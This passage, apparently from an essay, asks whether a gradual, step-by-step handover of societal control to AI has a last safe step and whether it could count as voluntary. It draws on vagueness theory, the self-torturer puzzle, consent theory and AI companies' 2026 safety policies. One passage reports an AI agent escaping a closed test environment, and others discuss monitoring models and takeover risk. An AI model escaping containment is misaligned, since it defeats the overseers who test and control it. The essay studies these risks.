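|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | −1.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | −1.13 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| 0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

The collapse shows strong hysteresis, meaning that it persists even when the pressure is completely gone. Influence recovers only when *p* falls below −0.385, which requires pushing just as hard in the opposite direction, for example by paying organizations to give work back to people.

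People might not notice when they cross the threshold. Suppose pressure rises from 0.38 to 0.39 and stays there, and one unit of time in the model is a year. Influence then takes about 23 years to sink from 0.63 to 0.34, and only a little over three more to reach −1. A sudden cut in pressure to 0.3 would bring influence back up to 0.79 during those 23 years, but would fail after that. For a government that can make this cut, the point of no return therefore comes more than two decades after pressure crosses the threshold, when little has visibly happened.

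A shock can also cause the collapse early. With no pressure, a crisis would have to reduce influence by 1 to cause it, but at a pressure of 0.38, a reduction of 0.11 is enough. This fits Kasirzadeh's idea that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society. Near the threshold, influence also recovers more slowly from small shocks, which might serve as a warning.

All of this depends on the feedback. In the equation d*x*/d*t* = 1 − *x* − *p*, which has none, a pressure of 0.39 lowers influence to 0.61, and removing the pressure restores it to 1. Nobody knows which equation is closer to the truth. The model also represents the influence of billions of people as one number and assumes that they don't respond to pressure.

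### How societies push back

The model can include the resistance that Jedlička expects. Suppose that people push back harder the more influence they have lost, reducing the pressure by *k*(1 − *x*). If *k* is 0.5, influence collapses when the pressure before this reduction reaches 0.636, compared with 0.385 without resistance. Influence recovers once that pressure falls below 0.364, so no push in the opposite direction is needed. If *k* is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and influence declines and recovers along the same path.

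Resistance could therefore prevent the collapse altogether, but *k* would have to stay high even as strikes became less effective. People would also have to notice a loss that looks small for many years.

Countries have given up technologies they depended on heavily. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity. From September 2013 to August 2015, none of its reactors was running. Japan imported expensive gas and oil to compensate, and later restarted some of the reactors.

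In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, which penalized them for refusing to join. Industry developed substitutes, and countries later phased out most of the chemicals.

These examples are good evidence that a widely used technology can be abandoned. They are weaker evidence about AI, because people gave up one way of producing electricity or cooling food but kept their ability to make decisions. Japan could also fall back on gas- and oil-fired power plants whose staff already knew how to run them. A ministry that wanted to take its work back from AI would need officials who had kept doing some of it.

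## Whether a process without a sharp boundary has a last safe step

A ministry with 50 officials who can still do a job by hand could take that job back from AI, and presumably it still could after one of them left. The same seems true after each later departure. But repeating this reasoning 50 times leads to the false conclusion that the ministry could take the job back with none of them left.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the Greek philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for inventing it in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains don't make a heap.

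### The argument that control is never lost

For a country that could delegate 1,000 tasks to AI, the argument goes as follows:

1. Before the first delegation, people are in control.
2. If people are in control after *n* delegations, they are still in control after *n* + 1.
3. Therefore people are in control after all 1,000 delegations.

The second line is shorthand for 1,000 separate premises, one for each delegation. Each looks plausible, since hardly anyone would say that control of a country depends on whether software sorts the mail in one more office. But the premises also work backwards. If people are not in control after 1,000 delegations, they weren't after 999 either, and so on down to zero, which would mean they had no control before they delegated anything.

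The argument is a puzzle only if every step is small. In the earlier example of five stages of policymaking, automating the last stage did 16 times as much damage as automating the first. When steps are that unequal, the second premise is false for some of them.

### Sharp, hidden and vague thresholds

The power company described earlier needs 40 people to run its grid by hand. If it knows this from regular drills, the threshold is sharp and visible. The company can let its staff shrink from 41 to 40 but not from 40 to 39, and anyone can identify the premise that fails.

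A company that hasn't run its grid by hand for years may also need an exact minimum number of people to do it, but not know what that number is. Suppose its engineers think the minimum is equally likely to be any number from 41 to 60. With 60 people the company can certainly run the grid, with 59 the chance is 95 percent, with 50 it is 50 percent, and with 40 it is zero. Each departure in this range lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, so it isn't harmless, even though most of the departures will turn out not to have been the decisive one. The company could learn more about the minimum by switching off the AI for a weekend. The tipping point in the earlier model of human influence also has an exact value that the people living through the change can't see.

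Now suppose the company has run every drill it can think of. With 60 people it can supply all its customers by hand. With 50 it has to cut off a few villages on winter evenings, with 40 it can supply only hospitals and city centers, and with 30 only hospitals. Another drill won't settle whether a company with 45 people can still run its grid by hand, because the company already knows what would happen. The remaining question is how much the phrase "run its grid" covers. This is the only case in which the missing boundary is a matter of language, and philosophers call such a phrase vague.

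People who mistake a hidden threshold for a vague one may stop looking for something a test would reveal. The company would make the opposite mistake if it kept paying for research when it only had to decide which customers it must be able to supply. A handover of a whole society would probably involve both hidden and vague thresholds. Whether people could restart the banks without AI is a question of fact, though perhaps nobody has checked. Whether a society that could restart its banks but not its ministries still controls its direction depends partly on what "controls" means.

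### What theories of vagueness imply

Suppose a ministry could delegate 1,000 tasks and would need one day to take back each one. Everyone agrees that it is in control if it could take back everything it has delegated within 100 days, and that it isn't if it would need 400 days or more. Between 100 and 400 days, people have no settled way of using the phrase "in control".

Epistemicists such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson hold that the phrase has a sharp boundary anyway. On their view, one delegation, say the 237th, is the last after which the ministry is still in control, so exactly one of the 1,000 premises is false. The boundary depends on how everybody is disposed to use the phrase, which is too complicated for anyone to work out. So there is a last safe step, but unlike the power company's hidden minimum, it could not be found by any test.

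Williamson adds that when knowledge is inexact, people can know that a case lies inside a boundary only if very similar cases also lie inside it. The last step the ministry can know to be safe therefore comes before the last safe step. Even supporters of epistemicism concede that its sharp boundaries are hard to believe. The boundary may also move as usage changes. If people got used to ministries that would need 300 days and still said they were in control, that statement might become true, but the ministries would still need 300 days.

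Supervaluationists, following the philosopher Kit Fine, think that usage leaves the boundary undecided. People could make "in control" precise by choosing any limit from 100 to 399 days, and each choice would fit the way they already talk. A statement counts as true if it is true on every such choice. Some step is the last safe one whichever limit they choose, so it is true that there is a last safe step. But the step is different for each limit, so it isn't true of any particular step that it is the last safe one. Critics find it strange that there could be a last safe step when no particular step is the last safe one.

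The first 100 delegations are safe on every acceptable limit, but this does not give the ministry a sharp boundary, because the word "acceptable" is vague too. Someone could reasonably propose 90 or 110 days as the lowest acceptable limit. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

On a degree theory, statements can be partly true. "The ministry is in control" might be completely true up to 100 delegations, lose 1/300 of its truth with each further one, and be completely false at 400. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, if the second half of an if–then statement is less true than the first, the whole statement falls short of full truth by the difference. Each of the 300 premises in this range is then true to a degree of 299/300, or about 0.997, which explains why people accept them one by one, but the losses add up to 1. On this view, the ministry becomes slightly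 less in control with each step over a long stretch, and no step is the last safe one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to degree theories, including the question of where the numbers come from and the fact that some cases don't fit on one scale. For example, one ministry might be able to take back tax collection quickly but not the courts, while another might be able to do the reverse. There may be no answer to which is more in control.

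Diana Raffman, another philosopher of vagueness, looked instead at what happens when a speaker goes through such a series case by case. At some point the speaker has to switch from "in control" to "not in control", and at that moment becomes inclined to reclassify some of the cases just passed. If Raffman is right, people who conclude that they have lost control will tend to think they lost it earlier. Her critics reply that this explains how people behave but doesn't solve the paradox.

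The ministry already knows it would need 237 days, and it can judge whether that is too long without waiting for philosophers to agree. The answer depends on what might happen in the meantime, such as a war or a failure of the AI system. None of the theories gives the ministry reason to think that one more delegation is always safe.

### The self-torturer

A similar problem arises for choices, even when the person choosing knows everything relevant. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, numbered 0 to 1000. According to Philosophy, et cetera's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), the man can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, but he can tell distant ones apart, and the high settings are excruciating. Once a week he may try all the settings and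 compare them. He then either stays at his current setting or moves up by one and receives $10,000. He can never move back down.

Every week he has a good reason to move up one setting, because he will be $10,000 richer and feel no different. At setting 1000 he has $10 million but is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. White (2017) thinks he seems to have good reason for this preference, since being rich doesn't make up for terrible and unending pain. His preferences therefore run in a circle, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, yet prefers 0 to 1000. Better information wouldn't help him, since he could try setting 1000 in the first week.

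An insurance company could get into the same position by letting AI decide one type of claim after another. Each handover saves $10,000 a year, and no manager notices any change in how well the company could cope without the system. After 1,000 handovers the company saves $10 million a year, but its experts have left and nobody can correct the system's decisions. The managers would give up the savings to have the old arrangement back, but they can't. In a government the ministers also change, so each new minister compares the next step with the arrangement the last one left.

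The puzzle arises only for those who prefer the situation before the handover to the one after it is complete. An insurer that would be happy to run entirely on AI, for example, has no reason to stop at any step.

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance, say 200, and keep to it. But when he reaches 200, he will still prefer 201. Under the usual theory of rational choice, people should not pass up something they prefer all things considered, so Quinn concluded that the theory needed to change.

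White finds this approach incomplete because its supporters have to explain what makes a plan reasonable and why the man shouldn't revise it later. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that moving up might always satisfy the man's preferences best, but denies that he always ought to do it.

In 1997 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy objected that a rational man wouldn't prefer every step in the first place. They argued, roughly, that two settings may feel the same in a single comparison, but if the man rated his pain many times at each setting, his average rating would have to rise somewhere between 0 and 1000. Suppose he would pay $20 million to avoid going from 0 to 1000. Avoiding a step is then worth $20,000 to him on average, twice what he receives for taking it, so at least one step must be a bad deal. A defender of Quinn can answer that an increase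 in current he can't feel does him no harm, so the harms of the steps don't add up in this way.

The objection looks stronger for delegation than for pain, because loss of control doesn't depend on how anything feels. The insurer can count its remaining experts and estimate how long it would take to decide claims by hand. Those numbers change with each step even if no manager notices. If the company put a price on those changes, it would probably find some types of claims where $10,000 a year wasn't enough.

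Tenenbaum and Raffman offered a different solution in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). They point out that many projects aren't completed at any definite moment. Their main example is writing a book, where both the required quality and the time allowed are vague. A writer can take any one day off without ruining the book, but not every day. The self-torturer wants money, but he also wants a life without much pain, and no single increase in the setting makes that life impossible. He may therefore move up on any particular occasion as long as he stops in time, and many settings would be reasonable places to stop.

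If staying in charge of one's own company is also a vague project, the insurer's managers could go wrong overall without making a mistake on any particular day. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, at least one decision was a mistake. An auditor who later reviewed all 1,000 decisions might find each one defensible, but on Tenenbaum and Raffman's account this wouldn't clear the managers.

White also calls this account incomplete. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2016) objects that such interests are graded, not vague. Someone who wants less pain wants as little as possible, rather than some blurry "little enough". Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if vague projects are only sorites arguments in another form, they give no reason to revise the standard theory of rational choice, and that the account fails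 even for the self-torturer.

In practice, all of these views leave the insurer with a range of sensible places to stop, so the company would have to choose one itself.

### Steps taken by many agents

The self-torturer takes every step himself, but in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a case in which many people each take a step. A thousand torturers have one victim each, and every torturer turns up the current on his victim's machine a thousand times, each time by an amount too small to feel. They then change their procedure so that each torturer presses a button once, which turns up the current on all 1,000 machines by the same small amount. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one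 of a set of acts that together harm people.

Quinn's advice doesn't help here, because nobody controls the whole series. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can save $1 million by delegating a function to AI, but each delegation does $2 million in damage, spread evenly over all the firms at $2,000 each. A firm that delegates is $998,000 better off, whatever the others do. If all the firms delegate, each saves $1 million but suffers $2 million in damage. The self-torturer, by contrast, suffers all the harm that his choices cause.

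Arntzenius and McCarthy also applied their objection to groups. If some presses of the button raise the pain on average, the torturers who make those presses do harm. Each firm does $2 million in damage, which looks negligible only because no one else bears more than $2,000 of it.

A limit that one firm sets for itself may still be useful if others follow. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that organizations give control to AI "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it, because they leave nobody in a position to refuse. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms for holding decision-makers to account and found that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This is encouraging for a firm that wants to go first, but if the fifty are mechanisms that lasted, the count leaves out the single-party rules that failed.

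### Lines drawn by convention

An arbitrary line can hold if everyone expects everyone else to respect it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people find such lines. In the 1950s he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better a time to meet than 12:20, but it stands out, so people expect each other to choose it. Options like this are now called Schelling points.

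Schelling thought that limits in war work in a similar way. Enemies could keep to "no poison gas" without discussing it, while "a little poison gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. In November 2024, the presidents of the US and China affirmed a comparable limit for AI, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "No AI" is a clear rule for that decision, but it is no longer available for most office work, where any limit would have to specify how much AI is allowed.

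Scott Alexander applied the idea to gradual change in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a 2012 post about why someone might refuse a harmless first step. In its main example, Gandhi is offered $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 percent less reluctant to commit murder. He could do a lot of good with the first million and would still be almost as peaceful as before. But the first pill also makes him slightly less opposed to taking a second, and this continues until he is murderous. Gandhi's preferences change with each step, unlike the self-torturer's. Delegation could also change preferences, since officials who have never done a job themselves may see less reason to keep it in human hands.

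Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a fence by deciding to take five pills and no more. He could equally have chosen four or six, so he needs something that makes five special. He might swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend matters because, after five pills, Gandhi will want to move the fence for the same kind of reason as before.

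### The AI companies' lines in 2026

AI companies have set several stopping points of this kind for themselves. Most concern how capable a company lets its models become rather than how many decisions society hands over, but they show whether a company keeps to a stopping point when doing so becomes expensive.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, specified levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, one of the lower levels led Anthropic to switch on stricter safeguards for some of its models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could do this alone and at a reasonable cost.

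Anthropic expected the higher lines to be much more burdensome, and on February 24, 2026, before it had reached them, it removed its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason: if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry. It commits to the demanding measures only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are taking them too.

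Anthropic found that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies might have helped, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies were finished.

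Part of this ambiguity came from a hidden threshold, since a good enough experiment could establish whether a model helps amateurs make a weapon. Another part came from vagueness. The threshold concerns models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", and no experiment will show how much help is significant. Anthropic took precautions despite its doubts, but it concluded that a company unsure whether it has crossed a line can't easily persuade governments and rivals to act.

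Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus stays tied to the mast because he has ordered his crew beforehand not to untie him. Anthropic had no one to hold it to its policy, since it could rewrite the policy itself. It revised the new version three times by May 26. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any AI company's promises about safety.

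In November Anthropic met a threshold that was still in the policy. The threshold is AI speeding up AI research so much that one year brings progress that would otherwise have taken two. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it applies if the company observes or expects such a doubling. On November 10 Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

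Twice the normal pace is a natural threshold, as round numbers often are. But people still have to estimate the pace, and the outside evaluator METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's own August report. A threshold that also counts expected acceleration can apply in time. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast the company doesn't publish. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

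The declaration did not trigger an automatic pause. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats from people or AI systems inside the company. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behavior and reports that outside experts review. It recommends that the whole industry do more, including making a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to help cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. According to Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

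Three weeks later Anthropic did slow down. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off the main phase of training its next model. He explained that the company had recently decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident caused it and that the company would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next ones.

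The delay is evidence that a company can make a real sacrifice without waiting for its competitors. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic wouldn't slow frontier AI development on its own. But the delay is weaker evidence about whether companies keep to limits they set well in advance, because the company decided on the higher standard shortly before applying it. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years.

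On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for every leading AI company. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it, so it has not yet triggered any limits.

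OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. A limit on perplexity would be sharp, and evaluators with access to the models could see when a company crossed it. But perplexity doesn't measure whether people can still monitor a model, which matters more but is also vaguer, since people might understand most of a model's actions but not all of them. Any particular limit would therefore be a convention, and companies would have to respect it even when a slightly lower score looked just as safe.

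OpenAI intends the limits to move. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads this as an elaborate way of having no limits. That reading goes too far if developers have to prove that their safeguards work before each increase, and a limit that could never rise would be hard to defend once safety had improved. Still, a limit that rises by 5 percent at a time more than doubles after 15 increases. If each proposal is compared only with the previous limit, the companies will be in the self-torturer's position.

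OpenAI has also stopped work without an agreed limit. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and it reports that the pause hurt its competitive position. An escape is much easier to recognize than a gradual rise in capability, and OpenAI could pause without anyone first agreeing on a definition.

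## Whether voluntary steps add up to a voluntary handover

If no step in a gradual handover stands out as the last safe one, there may also be no step at which people agreed to the whole handover. The result may therefore not be voluntary, even though someone agreed to each step without being forced or tricked, as the hospital's managers did.

An act is voluntary, roughly, if someone entitled to decide does it knowingly and has an acceptable alternative, though philosophers dispute which of these conditions are necessary. Competition may leave some managers without an acceptable alternative. But even if every manager were free to refuse, it would be unclear whether people can knowingly choose an outcome when each of them considers only one part of it.

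### The aggregation argument

The case against calling a gradual handover voluntary goes as follows:

1. People choose an outcome voluntarily only if they considered that outcome.
2. In a gradual handover, nobody considers the total.
3. Therefore nobody voluntarily chooses the total.

Medical consent somewhat supports the idea that people have to consider the outcome itself. Consent to a whole usually covers its ordinary parts. A patient who agrees to an operation also agrees to the stitches, even if the surgeon doesn't describe each one. But agreeing to each part separately may not amount to agreeing to the whole. Over several years, ten doctors might each order a scan and explain the small dose of radiation it involves. If nobody mentioned the total dose, the patient could fairly say she never agreed to it.

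But this is too strict as a general rule. Someone who buys a $12 lunch on 250 working days spends $3,000 a year, perhaps without adding it up. The spending is still voluntary, because she made every purchase herself and could have worked out the total in a minute. It seems enough that people considered the outcome or could easily have done so.

It is less clear how easily people could work out the total of their delegations. By late 2026 anyone could read about gradual disempowerment on a news site. But an official who automates one stage of policymaking would also need to know what other departments have automated, and perhaps nobody has kept a list. The lunch buyer also makes and pays for every purchase, whereas a manager might take three steps out of a million in a handover that affects everybody.

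People may be partly to blame for a handover they should have seen coming, but that doesn't mean they consented to it. A driver who races through a town at night takes a risk voluntarily and deserves blame if he hits someone. But it would be odd to say he agreed to the accident, and the person he hit certainly didn't agree to it.

Altman considered what the steps add up to when he called a gradual handover a terrible idea, so it isn't literally true that nobody does. But he wasn't deciding whether it should happen, and the managers who take the steps are mostly deciding other things. A government could change this by adding to every proposed delegation a list of those already made and an estimate of how long it would take to reverse them all.

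Officials could see the total and still not have chosen it. Quinn's self-torturer knows what every setting feels like, but he can never go back to 0. To choose the total, officials would have to compare the whole arrangement with the one before the first delegation and be able to return to the earlier one.

If the aggregation argument works, it shows that a gradual handover would lack consent, but not that it would wrong anyone. Nobody chose for English to lose most of its case endings, for example, but it didn't happen against anyone's will either, and nobody has a complaint about it.

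### Free steps from a fair start

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that an outcome can be just even if nobody chose it. He asks readers to start from whatever distribution of money they think is fair, perhaps equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each home-game ticket, and fans drop that money into a box with his name on it. A million people attend that season, so he receives $250,000 and the shares are no longer equal. But the fans were entitled to spend their money as they liked, and everyone else still has what they had before.

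Philosophy Etc's *Just Transfer* (2005) quotes Nozick's general principle that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." Steps are just if they involve no force or fraud. In Nozick's example of fans paying to watch Wilt Chamberlain play basketball, the fans don't have to think about the final distribution of money for it to be just.

In a version with AI, a million savers might each let the same system invest $10,000 for them. The system would then direct $10 billion, and companies would try to please it as they try to please any large investor. If nobody used force or fraud, the principle gives no grounds for complaint about the system's influence.

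Nozick's best support is that, to preserve the original shares, a government would have to keep stopping people from doing what they want with their own money, or keep taking the money back. And if every unplanned overall result were illegitimate, very little in society would be legitimate. Most old towns, for example, have a street plan that nobody ever approved as a whole.

Elsewhere in the book, Nozick tells a story about authority instead of money. People sell shares in the right to make certain decisions about their own lives, and they keep trading until a giant shareholders' meeting governs everyone. This resembles a gradual handover to AI, except that the power goes to other people.

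But Nozick's principle is about justice, and an outcome can be just without being voluntary. If he is right, a handover that began from a fair situation might wrong nobody, but humanity would still not have chosen it. Nozick also limited what people may accumulate. Nobody may acquire all the drinking water in a desert and charge whatever they like for it, even if they acquired each source fairly. His own theory would therefore give grounds for objecting if AI systems came to control everything people need to live.

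The best-known reply is the philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995), which set out to refute what Cohen saw as Nozick's main argument against socialism. Cohen pointed out that the fans agree to pay 25 cents to watch a game without seeing what all their payments add up to. It doesn't follow that they agree to live in a society where one man has $250,000 more than they do and the power that comes with it.

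Cohen also denied that everyone else is unaffected. People who stayed at home keep their money, but what they can do with it depends partly on how much others have. In the savings example, someone who never used the AI system still has $10,000 to invest, but companies now have less reason to care what she thinks because the system controls a million times as much.

Free steps can also go wrong through ignorance. In an example of Cohen's that the blog Philosophy Etc retells, someone sells a diamond cheaply while both the seller and the buyer think it is glass. The buyer later discovers its value and keeps it. Neither behaved badly during the sale, but the result doesn't seem entirely just. Nozick's principle could make an exception for exchanges made in ignorance, but these are so common that the principle would then justify few real markets. A reader of the blog replied that the buyer's wrong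 was keeping the diamond after learning what it was.

Like the seller, the ministry that didn't replace its last forecasters gave up far more than it realized. If the blog's reader is right, a handover made in ignorance becomes wrong only when someone discovers what has happened and refuses to undo it, but by then it may be impossible to undo.

Cohen's reply shows only that agreeing to pay Chamberlain a quarter doesn't imply agreeing to make him rich. Some fans might have agreed to that too if someone had asked, and might even be delighted to do it. A fan who objected would still have little reason to stay at home, because one quarter makes almost no difference to the total. Telling people the total might therefore not change what they do.

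### The railway to Ithaca

Kahn, the economist who described the tyranny of small decisions in 1966, took the idea from a railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. Only the trains ran reliably in all weather, but they were slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus whenever the weather allowed. The passenger line didn't cover its costs and closed in May 1959. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the commuters were dismayed.

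Each traveler had been choosing how to make one trip, assuming the train would still be there next time. The railway had to make a single long-term choice, whether to run the line at all, and it could judge demand only by ticket sales. People also valued being able to take the train in a snowstorm, but ticket sales didn't reflect this because nobody paid for that option.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the line costs $200,000 a year to run and serves 10,000 people, who each spend $12 a year on tickets. The railway takes in only $120,000, so it closes the line. But if each person would have given up to $25 a year to keep it, the line was worth $250,000 a year to them, more than it cost. Under the test Kahn proposed, the closure was a market failure if people would have pledged more each year than they paid.

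There is little evidence that the Ithaca line passes the test. Kahn asked himself what he would have pledged and concluded that it was more than he had been paying. The commuters' dismay suggests the same about them, but unlike a pledge, it cost them nothing. Kahn's more general claim doesn't depend on whether the line passes. He wrote only that it is "not necessarily true" that consumers would have voted for the result of their purchases. They might have, but we can't tell from what they bought.

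Customers who choose AI over human accountants could be in the travelers' position. Every year it makes sense for each customer to take the cheaper service and assume a human accountant will be available if something goes wrong. If enough customers do this, the last firm with human accountants closes, even though all of them would have paid a little to keep it open. A voluntary fund might not save it, because each customer would be tempted to let the others pay. A government could pay some firms to stay available, as some countries pay power stations to stand by for cold evenings.

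In Ithaca, the railway's managers knew they were ending the service, and angry residents knew whom to complain to. In a gradual handover to AI, there might be nobody who makes the overall decision, and so nobody to complain to.

### Three votes that pass and a result nobody voted for

Travelers buying tickets don't think of themselves as voting, but even when people vote on every delegation, the combined result can lack support. Suppose three citizens vote on whether AI should take over tax audits (A), disability benefits (B) and hospital budgets (C).

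| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 |

AI takes over all three functions. Two thirds of voters supported each delegation, but no one supported all three, because every citizen voted to keep one function in human hands.

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) study this kind of result in *The paradox of multiple elections*. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the winning combination can be the one with the fewest votes. With only three voters, it ties for last place with four other combinations that also get no votes. In a draft of the paper, they show that with 13 voters the winning combination can be the only one that nobody voted for.

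They also found a real case, from November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide proposals. None of the roughly 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County was on the winning side of the county's vote on all 28. This is not very surprising, since there are more than 268 million ways to answer yes or no 28 times. Three of the proposals are better evidence because they all concerned borrowing for the environment. The county's voters approved two and rejected the third. Fewer than 6 percent had voted for that combination, while 26 percent had voted for all three and 25 percent for none.

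Ana, Ben and Chloe's separate votes don't show how they would have voted on the whole package. As Brams and colleagues point out, the winning combination can be nobody's first choice even when there is no other combination that most voters prefer to it. Suppose each citizen gains 2 points for every delegation they like and loses 1 for the one they dislike. In one version of the story, the points just add up. In another, each citizen loses another 5 points when AI runs all three functions, because no experienced officials are left to step in if the system fails.

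| | Points simply add up | All three together cost 5 more |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0 | 0 |
| A citizen's favorite pair | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | −2 |
| Vote on all three or none | passes 3–0 | fails 0–3 |

Each citizen's favorite is a pair in both versions, so they would fill in the same three ballots. But the package passes unanimously in one version and fails unanimously in the other, so we can't tell from the separate votes whether people accept the package.

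An all-or-nothing vote can block delegations that would benefit everyone. In the version where the vote fails, any two delegations would have left every citizen better off than none, with at least 1 point per citizen. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people vote for as many combinations as they like, or rank them. This works for three delegations, but 1,000 delegations can be combined in about 10<sup>301</sup> ways. A government could more easily hold a vote on a limit, such as how long it may take to return all the work to people, and let ministers choose the delegations.

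The citizens could also vote on one delegation at a time. If passing all three loses each citizen 5 more points, and two have already passed, every citizen will vote against the third, but only if they know about the other two. This is another reason to publish a running total. However, *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* models perfectly rational voters who know one another's preferences, and finds that voting on issues in sequence can still leave them with a combination they all rank near the bottom. Changing the order of the votes doesn't always prevent this.

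### Tacit consent

People might have tacitly agreed to the handover even if nobody voted on it as a whole. The English philosopher John Locke faced a similar difficulty in 1689, because he thought that legitimate government rests on consent and hardly anyone had explicitly given it. He answered that people consent tacitly by enjoying the benefits of a government's territory, even if they only lodge there for a week or travel on its roads. By the same reasoning, anyone who uses an AI-run bank or clinic would consent to a society run by AI.

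The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. Staying on board doesn't mean the man accepts the captain's authority, since he would have to jump into the sea to leave.

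People born after a handover would be in the position of Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship asleep. Hume's reply is weaker against those who delegated earlier, because they chose to do so. But they agreed to use particular services when they could easily have used others, which is not the same as agreeing to be governed.

Hume still thought that people owe governments allegiance, because society couldn't survive without it. Someone defending a handover could similarly argue that AI systems should govern because they do it well. But that would be a case for governing without consent, so it wouldn't make the handover voluntary.

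Silence is sometimes real consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a company chairman who announces a new time for the next meeting and asks whether there are any objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed, because the members know they are being asked, have a definite time to answer, and can easily object. In a gradual handover, nobody asks the public whether it has any objections. Tacit consent therefore can't substitute for a moment when the public explicitly agrees, since it also requires a particular time when people are asked.

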